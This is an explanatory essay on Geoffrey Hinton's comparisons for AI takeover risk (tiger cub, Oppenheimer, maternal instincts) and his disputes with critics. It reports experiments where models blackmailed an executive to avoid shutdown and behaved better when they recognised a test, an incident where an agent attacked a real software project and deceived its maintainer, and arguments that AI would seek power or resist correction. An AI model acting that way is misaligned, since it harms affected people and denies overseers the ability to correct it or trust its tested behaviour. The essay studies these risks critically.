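# Geoffrey Hinton's comparisons for AI risk: the tiger cub, Oppenheimer, nuclear weapons and climate change

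## Hinton's warning and the use of comparisons

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies most of today's artificial intelligence. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of many simple connections. Since 2023 Hinton has warned that AI may take control away from people. He explains the danger largely through comparisons with a tiger cub, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, nuclear weapons and climate change.

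Hinton studied experimental psychology and turned to computers to find out how brains learn. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published a paper that made backpropagation widely known. The procedure works backwards from a network's error to calculate how much each connection contributed to it, so that a program can correct all the connections together. CBS News, in *“Godfather of AI” Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, traces today's chatbots to a method he proposed that year for predicting the next word in a sequence. In 2012 he and two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, a network that won a contest in recognising objects in photographs by such a wide margin that much of the field changed course. He worked for Google from 2013 to 2023, and in 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

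Hinton's warning is about superintelligence, an AI system much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. He fears a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people survive. Takeover is one kind of existential risk, a term that covers any risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Press reports of his views often fail to distinguish takeover from extinction.

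### Why he changed his mind in 2023

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023. Nolan reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* that he left so he could speak about the dangers of AI without being constrained by his ties to a large company. He had expected machines smarter than people to be at least 30 to 50 years away, and had assumed that networks would improve by becoming more like brains. That spring he came to suspect that digital networks already had something brains lack. The University of Toronto, introducing an interview with him, called it "an unexpected advantage over our own" intelligence.

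The advantage comes from copying. A network's knowledge sits in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, and engineers can load exactly the same weights onto thousands of machines. Each copy then reads a different part of the data and computes a gradient: a list with one entry for every weight, showing which way to change that weight to reduce the error. The machines average these lists, and every copy applies the average. In symbols, suppose K copies share the weights w, and copy k computes the gradient g_k from its own data. Each copy then replaces w with

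w − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)/K,

where η is a small step size. The copies are still identical after the step, and each now carries something of what the others learned from data it never saw.

People can't pool their learning in this way. Brains are analogue and no two are wired alike, so a connection strength that is useful in one brain would be useless in another, and people have to share what they learn through language. In a July 2025 interview at AI for Good, a United Nations conference in Geneva, Hinton said that a sentence carries on the order of 100 bits, while copies of a network with a trillion weights share trillions of bits when they average their gradients (dig.watch, *Are we creating alien beings?*, 2025). Each exchange between copies therefore carries at least ten billion times as many bits as a sentence.

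The ratio probably exaggerates the difference in learning, because much of a gradient is redundant or noise, and a short sentence can remind a listener of a great deal they already know. But even divided by a million, Hinton's figure would be ten thousand to one. The more serious problem is that the argument only addresses ability. A system that learns much faster than people might still do what they ask. To conclude that AI would take over, Hinton also needs the premise that AI agents would seek power because power helps with almost any goal.

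### What the percentages measure

At first Hinton declined to estimate the chance of AI wiping out humanity. When CBS asked him in March 2023, he laughed and put it somewhere between 0 and 100 per cent, adding only that it was "not inconceivable", according to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*.

The range later associated with Hinton is 10 to 20%, but the event it refers to varies. He gave the range on BBC Radio 4 in December 2024, with a period of 30 years. Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI* (2024) described the event as extinction in one paragraph and as "catastrophic consequences" in the next. On CBS in April 2025, he was more specific, giving 10 to 20% as the chance that AI systems "will take over". He stated no period and called the figure a "wild guess". At AI for Good that July, the interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, suggested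 about 20% for a catastrophe within 20 years. Hinton accepted this, "more or less", and said that such numbers "are all just gut feelings". They also agreed that the figure meant a 20% chance of losing everyone, not the certain loss of a fifth of humanity.

Later reports have not settled which event Hinton's estimate refers to. According to Storyboard18, Hinton told CNN in December 2025 that AI had a 10 to 20% chance of taking over the world. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, applied the same range to human extinction within 30 years. Assuming extinction would result from a takeover, the two probabilities can be equal only if a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. It seems more likely that some of the reporting is imprecise. Hinton's April 2025 statement to CBS is the best one to rely on because he named the event himself.

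A much lower number appeared on 21 October 2026 in the headline of an interview by Alpañés (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, which quotes Hinton as putting the chance that AI "will destroy us" at 1%. The headline gives no period, and destruction is a narrower event than takeover. A 1% chance of destruction is compatible with a 10 to 20% chance of takeover if people survive most takeovers. Compared with the extinction figures, however, 1% would be a drop of ten times or more. Only eight days earlier, Hinton was arguing from a 10% chance in the Guardian (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). The headline alone is not enough to establish that he changed his view.

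### The dispute with Jensen Huang

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips train most large AI models. In September 2026 he told CBS that there was zero risk of AI ending the world by 2030. In *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, Dina (2026) contrasted this statement with his earlier advice that laboratories should slow down if they felt out of control. Days after speaking to CBS, Huang was asked about Hinton's estimate by the journalist Ezra Klein on a New York Times podcast. "All of his predictions have been wrong," Huang answered. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reported that he also called the 10% "not grounded on science" and said that such predictions do harm, for instance by frightening young people away from college.

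Huang's evidence about the record was a forecast from 2016, when Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because networks would read scans better than doctors within about five years. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, notes that Huang cited it as a prediction that proved wrong. It was wrong, and Hinton had admitted this at AI for Good the year before. He told Thompson that he had been thinking only of interpreting images, had been wrong "by about a factor of three" on the timing, and had underestimated how conservative the medical profession is.

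The admission doesn't cover the whole mistake. Radiologists also advise on treatment, so the advice to stop training them would have been bad even if the software had arrived on time. The episode is a reason to distrust the dates Hinton predicts, particularly when an outcome depends on how fast institutions adopt a technology. It is weaker evidence that he overrates the technology itself, because he has also underestimated its progress. He told CBS in 2025 that AI had developed faster than he expected.

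Huang complained that the 10% has no scientific basis, but Hinton had already conceded most of that point. Scribner notes that Hinton repeated the phrase "wild guess" on CNN in August 2026 and said there was not enough evidence to calculate precise probabilities. But a shortage of evidence does not support an estimate of zero either. The two men's numbers also contradict each other less directly than the quarrel suggests, because Huang's zero covers the period to 2030 and Hinton's estimates cover 20 or 30 years. They are closer still on what laboratories should do. Huang told Klein that companies should not release products they cannot control, that laboratories unable to contain their experiments would have to shut down, and that he supported outside safety auditors.

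Hinton replied in the Guardian interview of 13 October. According to Constantin, he said he was pointing to a serious risk and not predicting anything specific. He said that someone who heard that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing "wouldn't get on the bus". He added that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance".

### How to test a comparison

The bus is a small analogy that shows what to look for in the larger ones. An analogy applies a feature of a familiar case to an unfamiliar one to support a conclusion. Here the feature is a modest chance of disaster, and the conclusion is that such a chance can be reason enough to hold back. That part of the comparison works well, even with the 1% figure in the El País headline, since hardly anyone would board a bus with that chance of crashing either. A commuter taking two such buses a day could expect a crash within about two months.

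The bus comparison has several disanalogies, or differences between the two cases that weaken the conclusion. The passenger has heard the 10% from someone who presumably knows, whereas Huang disputes the source of the AI figure, so the example doesn't resolve his objection. Staying off a bus is a minor inconvenience, but holding back AI would delay benefits that Hinton himself expects in medicine and education. A passenger who stays behind is also safe, while a company or country that stops building AI remains exposed to whatever the others build. The comparison therefore supports taking the risk seriously, but it is much less useful for deciding what to do about it.

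The philosopher Mary Hesse, writing about models in science in the 1960s, sorted the properties of two compared things into those they are known to share, those in which they are known to differ, and those whose status is still open. Analogies are useful for the open group, and a known difference weakens an analogy only when it bears on the open property in question. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims made for language models, objected in 2026 to Hinton's talk of creating "beings". Lichtenberg quotes his view that researchers are making "interactive fiction", trained to predict the language of actual beings. This objection is central to whether AI systems feel anything, but it is relevant to whether they could take control only so far as taking control requires an inner life.

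Some comparisons illustrate a conclusion that rests on other grounds, so a speaker could drop them without weakening the case for it. Others supply part of the evidence, as when someone argues that an approach will work for one technology because it worked for another. A relevant difference between the two cases can make an illustration misleading, but it weakens the argument itself when the comparison is part of the evidence. Hinton introduced the tiger cub on CBS as the best way to understand the danger "emotionally", which suggests he meant it as an illustration, although listeners may well take it as proof.

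He keeps adding comparisons. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, reported two recent ones in November, the nuclear accident of the title and the arrival of "alien beings". Four older ones have done most to shape how the public understands his warning:

- **Oppenheimer (before 2023):** asked why he worked on AI, Hinton used to repeat a remark by the physicist who led the building of the atomic bomb, that one goes ahead with whatever is "technically sweet", as Alpañés recalls.
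- **Nuclear weapons (May 2023):** rival states could cooperate against nuclear war because all of them would lose it, and Hinton hopes they will cooperate against an AI takeover for the same reason.
- **Climate change (May 2023):** Hinton suggested that AI might prove the more urgent problem, which became "a bigger threat" in the headline of Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*.
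- **The tiger cub (April 2025, on CBS):** anyone who keeps a cub should worry unless they can be very sure that it won't want to kill them when it has grown up.

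## The tiger cub

Hinton first used the tiger cub comparison on CBS News as an appeal to feeling, and his only advice was to worry unless one could be "very sure" about the grown animal. He has used the comparison repeatedly since then, and now makes more of his argument with it.

At AI for Good on 9 July 2025, Hinton described a cuddly animal that is wonderful to watch at play, then said, "It's a tiger cub that can already blackmail you." He was referring to a language model that had threatened an engineer who was about to turn it off. This fits the original comparison awkwardly, since the cub is supposed to be harmless for now. In the dig.watch transcript, Thompson also extends the comparison, for instance by asking whether people could raise the most powerful cub to keep the others at bay.

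Later that month, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Hinton said that the owner of a tiger cub has "only two options": training it so that it never wants to kill, or getting rid of it, according to RT's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns governments to collaborate before it’s too late*. He added that people could not rely on switching off an AI that had outgrown them, because "we will be like three-year-olds and they will be like adults". RT mistakenly calls his Nobel the Peace Prize, so its wording deserves some caution. Hinton was still using the comparison more than a year later. On 22 September 2026, the Indian broadcaster NDTV used it in the headline *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*, for an interview in which he warned of potentially fatal consequences if nobody checks AI's development in time.

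### The argument inside the image

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the comparison runs as follows:

1. The cub is harmless now because it is weak.
2. It will grow stronger than its owner.
3. Its behaviour as a cub does not show how it will behave as an adult.
4. The owner therefore needs strong assurance, before it grows up, that it will not want to kill.

The argument also needs an unstated premise, that the owner could not correct a mistake afterwards.

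The comparison is most useful for showing that an AI's early good behaviour may be poor evidence of how it will behave once it is more powerful. A tiger cub's friendliness is poor evidence about the adult because a creature too weak to do harm will look harmless whatever its dispositions are. The same reasoning applies to AI. The comparison doesn't support the claim that AI will surpass people, which Hinton bases on the advantages of digital networks.

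The comparison also assumes that the adult is likely to be dangerous. Suppose the owner had a human baby instead of a cub. The baby is weak, it will probably grow stronger than its ageing parents, and its behaviour in the cot reveals very little about the adult. All three premises hold, yet nobody demands assurance that the baby won't kill its parents. People treat the two cases differently because they already know what most adult humans and adult tigers are like. Much of the comparison's force therefore comes from the choice of animal, and someone who expects AI to grow up strong and docile, like a carthorse, has no reason to be persuaded by it. Hinton needs a separate argument that a grown AI would be dangerous.

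### Why an AI might want control

At AI for Good, Hinton argued that an agent has to be able to create subgoals to be useful. For example, someone who wants to travel from Switzerland to North America must first get to an airport. Some subgoals help with almost any goal, and Hinton named two of them, getting more power and surviving. An agent wouldn't need a built-in survival instinct, he said, because it would work out that it can't finish a task if it has been turned off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already set out this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named it instrumental convergence.

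A little notation shows how much the argument establishes. Suppose an agent always picks the action that gives it the best chance of reaching its goal G. Let A be the set of actions open to it now, and let B be the larger set that more money, access or influence would open up. Then

max P(G | b), over all b in B ≥ max P(G | a), over all a in A,

because every action in A is also in B. Extra power can't lower the agent's best chance of success, and for most goals it raises it. But the inequality leaves out the cost of getting the power. An agent that tries to grab resources while people can still catch it and shut it down may well reduce its chances, so a weak agent would do better to cooperate. Once it is strong enough to succeed, the same calculation can favour taking control, without any change in its goal. This is a better reason than the tiger for thinking that good behaviour in a weak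 system may not last.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the agent cares only about G. A traveller who needs to reach the airport does not usually steal a car, even when that would help, because travellers also care about other things. Whether AI agents would seek power therefore depends on what else their training has led them to care about.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, thinks the danger is small. Thompson had spoken to LeCun the day before and put two of his objections to Hinton. One was that current systems cannot become very powerful, because they learn mostly from text, lack a model of the world and can't plan. Hinton answered that they were improving in all those areas. Later progress has confirmed this, as agents now carry out long tasks with little supervision. LeCun's other objection was that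 people would have to design bad intentions into an AI. Hinton replied with the subgoal argument and the blackmail case, saying that the AI "wasn't trained to do that."

The reply shows that harmful aims can arise without a designer who wants them, but not that they usually will. In a 2019 essay in *Scientific American*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and LeCun argued that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so a machine need not have it. The subgoal argument answers part of this objection because it assumes only competence and a goal, but it doesn't rule out that engineers can train in enough restraint.

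When Thompson asked how the cub would "devour everyone in this room", Hinton repeated his argument that digital intelligence may simply be a better form of intelligence and concluded that such systems "may not need us", without describing any killing. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) recounts a more concrete example he gave in September 2026, of an AI with the task of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. But an agent could understand that wish without sharing it, and Hinton said of present systems that "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them".

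He went on to say that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control from people, because "that's the way to get stuff done". The tiger cub comparison suggests death, but Hinton's argument is mainly about takeover. A tiger that kills its owner acts on an impulse to attack, whereas the AI he describes may have no hostility and may not kill anyone.

### How an AI differs from a tiger

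Evolution gave tigers their instincts, and a keeper can do little to change them in one cub. AI developers choose the training data, reward some behaviour and penalise other behaviour, and can run the same model thousands of times to see what it does. If anything, this should make an AI easier to tame, but developers can only reward what they can see. Much chatbot training uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the training favours the kinds that score well. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), Hinton said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that producing answers people like is not the same as pursuing the goals those people intended.

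Hinton also thinks that something like evolution is at work on AI. At a summit in New York in May 2026, he said that competition between warring groups had made humans loyal to their own side and nasty to others, and that the race between companies to build the most capable AI was likely to produce "things that aren't nice beings towards us" (reported by Lichtenberg). The analogy is loose because companies also compete to sell products that customers trust, and a model that deceives its users is a bad product, although customers, like raters, can only punish what they notice.

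Another difference is that people know what a grown tiger is like, but nobody has seen a superintelligence. The danger is therefore less certain than with a tiger, but this doesn't reassure the owner, since an animal of unknown species might be harmless or might be worse than a tiger. The image also understates Hinton's concern in one respect. People can keep adult tigers in zoos, despite the tigers' greater strength, because people are more intelligent. A superintelligence would be more intelligent than the people trying to contain it. This may be why he repeatedly uses children in his comparisons. In Toronto he compared human supervision of such a system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", and noted that there are few cases in nature of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent.

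The last difference concerns the choice Hinton offered in Shanghai. The owner of a tiger cub can give it to a zoo and lose only a pet, but Hinton doesn't believe that people will or should give up AI. *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes an interview that October in which he said that AI would not stop, and that its value in science, medicine and education was too great to refuse it because of the risk. If so, training is the only option left, and safety depends on whether it can work. He wants companies to have to show a regulator that an advanced model is safe before releasing it, as drug makers must with a new drug. Like the cub's owner, the regulator would need assurance of safety, which requires a test that can provide it.

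### Whether training gives assurance

The blackmail that Hinton mentions comes from experiments by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In the fullest set, published in June 2025, researchers gave 16 models from several developers a harmless business goal and the job of handling email at an invented company. Each model could learn from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

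Nobody had asked the models for blackmail, which supports Hinton's view and is evidence against the idea that an AI can have bad intentions only if someone designs them in. But the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use, where Anthropic knew of no such case. A smaller result from the same study matters more for the tiger cub comparison. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of runs when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, but in under 7% when it stated that it was in a test.

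Anthropic has since reported that its models from late 2025 onwards rarely or never blackmail anyone in this scenario. This improvement suggests that training can remove a specific bad behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence that the models' disposition has changed. The scenario has been public since mid-2025, so a newer model may recognise it, and the Opus 4 result shows how much recognition can affect behaviour.

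Even without this problem, counting good behaviour would not make an owner "very sure". If a model fails with probability p in each independent run, the chance of N clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. A thousand clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of three in a thousand, and an agent that runs a million times a day could fail 3,000 times a day at that rate. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in use as it does in tests.

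A more realistic case arose by accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing several models on a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, in 10 of which an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to the company's Claude Mythos 5, out of 43 runs, or about one in five. If both organisations counted in the same way, there was one among the other 79 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off safeguards that released models have. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and tried to deceive its maintainer. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

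In October the institute published a study of why this had happened, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replayed the test in simulation, recorded the models' actions and reasoning, and separately asked the models what the task allowed. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. This is close to the gap in Hinton's carbon dioxide example between knowing what people would want and acting on it. Mythos 5 was the worst case, but models from other providers showed similar behaviour.

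The study supports only part of Hinton's mechanism. The agents used harmful means to pursue a goal that people had given them, and nobody had designed the harm. The study shows little sign of an agent seeking lasting power or protecting its own existence. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic diagnosed "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

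Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If the models behaved well only because they recognised a test, the improvement gives no assurance about how they behave outside one. Bad behaviour is more informative, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat it as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because the models had poor grounds for believing they were in one.

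Newer models don't always behave better. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's new model made such attacks at a higher rate than its predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The attacks were all simulated, and the institute had again turned off the filters meant to block them. Training clearly changes what models do, but on this evidence it doesn't yet give anything like the assurance that the owner of a tiger cub would want.

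### The mother and the baby

In August 2025, less than three weeks after Shanghai, Hinton offered a different comparison at Ai4, a conference in Las Vegas. He said that the only model of a more intelligent thing under the control of a less intelligent one was "a mother being controlled by her baby". Fortune (2025) quotes him applying this to AI: "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." Rogelberg (2025) reports that he said tech companies should give AI models "maternal instincts", as an alternative to trying to dominate them.

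In the tiger cub comparison, people own the cub and must keep it obedient after it becomes stronger than they are. In the new image, people are weaker from the start, and their safety depends on the AI caring what happens to them. Hinton had been moving toward this view at AI for Good, where he wanted research on making the most powerful systems benevolent so that they could control malevolent ones, "because we won't be able to".

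The subgoal argument implies that care has one advantage over obedience. An agent that wants people to flourish can foresee that they would do worse if it stopped wanting this, so it has a reason to keep the motive. Hinton made this point at Ai4 when he said that most AI mothers would not want to lose the maternal instinct, "because they don't want us to die". But if training produced a slightly mistaken kind of care, such as concern for people's safety but not their freedom, the system would have the same reason to resist correction.

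Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford and a longtime friend of Hinton's, told CNN that week that this was the wrong way to frame it, and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection has some force. A baby controls its mother only in a narrow sense. It can get food and attention by crying, but the mother decides where they live. People in that position might be safe and well looked after and still have lost control of their future. The comparison also gives no reason to think that people would eventually take charge of their own lives, as babies do when they grow up.

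LeCun was more sympathetic. He called the idea a simplified version of his own proposal, in which engineers would build AI systems that could act only on the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails that include empathy. That is closer to obedience than what Hinton had in mind. Both proposals face practical difficulties. Evolution produced maternal care over millions of years, through hormones and shared genes, and Hinton admitted at the time that he did not know how to produce it in a machine. Developers would also have to check that they had succeeded, which would be hard because a model that can recognise tests of honesty could presumably recognise tests of affection too.

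Hinton has continued to argue that AI should be made to care about people, though he has not always used the image of a mother. Zhao's (2025) *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, published that December, describes him repeating the maternal version at the T-EDGE conference. In New York the following May, he spoke more generally of making "beings that care about us" and complained that nobody was putting much effort into it. By 20 October 2026, at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, he was using the image of a parent and a dependent child. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* reports that he told the Telegraph "we're toast" if developers fail to make AI care about people. He also questioned there whether a protective disposition could last in a system able to rewrite its own code, though he had seemed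 fairly confident at Ai4 that it could.

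## Oppenheimer and the scientist's responsibility

The Oppenheimer comparison is about what the people who build a dangerous technology owe everyone else. For years Hinton invited it by borrowing Oppenheimer's words to explain why he worked on AI. Oppenheimer was talking about the hydrogen bomb when he said them in 1954, at a hearing on whether the US government could still trust him with secrets.

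### "Technically sweet"

During the Second World War, Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his security clearance in December 1953 and revoked it after a four-week closed hearing the following spring. The energy secretary vacated that decision in December 2022, according to the US Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*.

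One issue at the hearing was Oppenheimer's attitude to the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 he had chaired a committee of scientists that advised against a crash programme to build one. The design at the time was clumsy and might never have worked, and the members also had moral objections to a weapon with no upper limit on its power. Early in 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design, and the scientists' resistance faded. Oppenheimer explained that when people see something "technically sweet", they "go ahead and do it", and argue about what to do with it only once they have had their "technical success". He said it had been the same with the atomic bomb.

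Oppenheimer was describing how scientists behave, including how his own objections had weakened. Hinton's paraphrase kept the part about going ahead but dropped the more troubling part, about arguing later. By the time a project succeeds, its sponsors usually want to use the result. The first nuclear test took place on 16 July 1945 and the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August, so scientists who waited for success before arguing had three weeks to do so. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, gave a similar account in testimony published in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. He said that he and his colleagues started thinking about the moral implications only around the time the bomb fell on Japan.

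Hinton was already echoing the remark in *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Raffi Khatchadourian's New Yorker profile of Nick Bostrom. At a Royal Society meeting in London, Hinton told Bostrom that he expected AI no sooner than 2070 and that political systems would use it "to terrorize people". Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

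In May 2023, as Hinton left Google, the New York Times reported that he no longer quoted Oppenheimer when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who had written for years about what he called the Oppenheimer Principle, found the moment "piquant" in a blog post, *‘The Godfather of AI’ Quits Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*. The half of Oppenheimer's sentence that Hinton used to leave out fits his career fairly well. He went ahead with the research for decades, and made the risk of losing control of AI his public cause only after chatbots had shown how well the technology worked.

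### Curiosity

The comparison tends to conflate three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that curiosity drives discovery whatever the consequences, that somebody else would have made the same discoveries anyway, and that the maker of a dangerous technology has a special duty to warn.

Curiosity convincingly explains Hinton's own career, much of which he spent on neural networks while most of the field thought they were a dead end. It explains much less about the present race, in which companies want profit and governments want an advantage over their rivals. Scientists' pursuit of a sweet idea only partly explains even the hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the work to continue in January 1950, a year before anyone had a good design, because the Soviet Union had just tested an atomic bomb.

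Scientists have also restrained their own research. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and the next year scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume. In *Geoffrey Hinton*, an October 2024 interview on the Nobel Prize website, Hinton called the biologists' self-restraint a good model and was impressed that they had managed to agree. He expected AI to be much harder to restrain because it has many more practical applications. On that view, the main obstacle is the demand for AI, which would remain even if every researcher lost interest in the puzzle.

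### The "normal excuse"

Hinton told the New York Times in 2023 that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. In his December 2025 interview with Zhao, he said that without him AI would have arrived only a week or two later.

The history partly supports the excuse. Seppo Linnainmaa published the mathematical core of backpropagation in 1970, Paul Werbos saw its use for neural networks in the 1970s, and LeCun published a version in 1985. A Swiss group was winning image-recognition contests with networks similar to AlexNet in 2011, a year before Hinton's team. But Hinton kept an unfashionable approach going and trained some of the people who later made it succeed, including Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI. Without his career's work, a delay of months or a few years seems more likely than a week or two, though there is no good way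 to measure it.

Even if the figure is right, it is a weaker excuse than it appears. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra year of preparation would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. Two weeks would then lower it by about 0.04 points, which in a population of eight billion means about three million fewer expected deaths. The delay would also have postponed medical benefits, so this doesn't show that Hinton should have stopped. But if the stakes are anywhere near as high as he believes, two weeks is not a small delay.

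Some philosophers would reject the excuse however short the delay. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If George refuses, a keener rival will take the job and push the research harder. Williams thought a morality that simply required George to accept was missing something, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. Someone who judges actions only by their results will give the normal excuse much more weight, and may think George has a duty to take the job.

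The excuse is also truer of individuals than of groups, since each researcher may be replaceable even when the field as a whole is not. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep their results on nuclear fission secret, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and others followed. The next year American physicists agreed as a group to withhold such papers, and publication largely stopped.

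In a passage from the 1990s quoted by The New Yorker, Bostrom made the broader claim that if nobody could guarantee that superintelligent machines would be harmless, "then they will probably be created nevertheless." Hinton can accept this as a forecast, but if he thought nothing could change the outcome, he would have no reason to ask governments to act. The normal excuse, that someone else would have done the work if he hadn't, also reduces Hinton's share of the credit for AI as much as his share of the blame.

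### Regret

Hinton has answered questions about regret in ways that look inconsistent:

- In the New York Times in May 2023, he said that a part of him regretted his life's work.
- "I don't really have regrets," he told Lazarus in the Spectator, giving the same excuse and adding that until very recently the benefits had looked as if they would be great.
- On the CBS programme 60 Minutes in October 2023, he had no regrets because of the potential benefits, according to the University of Toronto.
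- On the day of the Nobel announcement in October 2024, he told reporters that he would do the same again in the same circumstances, but was worried about where it might lead.
- In December 2025 he distinguished guilty regret, which means doing something one knows at the time to be wrong, from hindsight regret, as Zhao reports.
- In October 2026 he admitted to regretting his life's work to some extent, according to Alpañés.
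- In November 2026 he said that humans might turn out to have been better off never developing AI (Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*).

The distinction he drew in December 2025 removes most of the conflict, because he can deny that he acted wrongly and still be sorry about how things may turn out. But he has become less confident in the benefits. In 2023 they were his reason for having no regrets, whereas by November 2026 he was openly wondering whether they would be worth it. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing* reports that he feared "a huge gap between rich and poor" and a society "being torn apart". He was still describing a possibility, so the later remarks don't contradict the earlier ones, but they are considerably gloomier.

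His claim that he didn't foresee the danger is harder to accept in full. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said he didn't feel particularly guilty about his work of 40 years earlier, because nobody then had any idea that AI would advance so fast. This is persuasive about the 1980s, but by 2015 he expected governments to misuse AI, and he told Khatchadourian that there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. He mentioned the baby and its mother as an exception, ten years before he made that image famous in Las Vegas. He therefore had most of his present argument eight years before he left Google.

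He did not know when the danger would come. A danger that seems at least 55 years away leaves other people time to deal with it. That partly excuses him, but less than not having seen the danger at all would have.

### The duty to warn

Hinton told Bartlett that he now feels a duty to talk about the risks. The normal excuse, that someone else would have invented the technology anyway, undermines this duty if it comes from having helped to cause the danger, since someone who brought AI forward by only a week or two bears little responsibility. The excuse doesn't affect the duty if it comes from what he knows and the public's willingness to listen to him.

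Knowledge seems the better basis for a scientist's responsibility, but it gives LeCun the same duty as Hinton, and LeCun thinks the danger is small. Experts owe the public an honest account of what they believe and why, but they can still be wrong. Their knowledge also has limits. Oppenheimer could use physics to estimate roughly how large the explosion would be, but not to decide whether to drop the bomb on a city. Hinton similarly knows more about how networks learn than about how companies and governments will use them.

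Besides giving interviews, Hinton joined 400 scientists in October 2026 in calling for a global body to contain AI, as Constantin reports. He also approves of companies that warn while they build. Kennedy writes that he is pleased Anthropic is warning of the dangers of its own technology, and remarks that the company's new investors can't complain that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, didn't warn them. A company's warning deserves attention when it could hurt sales, but it doesn't settle whether the company should keep building. AI companies that worry about the risks often use a version of the normal excuse, arguing that less careful rivals would lead the field without them, just as George's replacement would be worse than George.

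### How like Oppenheimer is he?

Journalists have taken the comparison with Oppenheimer further than Hinton has. Scott Pelley's report for 60 Minutes, *“Godfather of Artificial Intelligence” Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), ended by comparing Hinton to Oppenheimer, who campaigned against the hydrogen bomb after building the atomic one and "found the world beyond his control". The same month, Fortune (2023) likened Hinton's call for governments not to build battlefield robots to Oppenheimer's efforts to stop world leaders developing nuclear weapons. This overstates Oppenheimer's opposition to nuclear weapons. He wanted international control of atomic energy and in 1949 opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but in the early 1950s he supported smaller nuclear weapons for battlefield use. After the Nobel announcement, Fortune (2024) called Hinton "both Prometheus and Cassandra" and put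 him among scientists torn between the desire to achieve and the impulse to reflect on the consequences.

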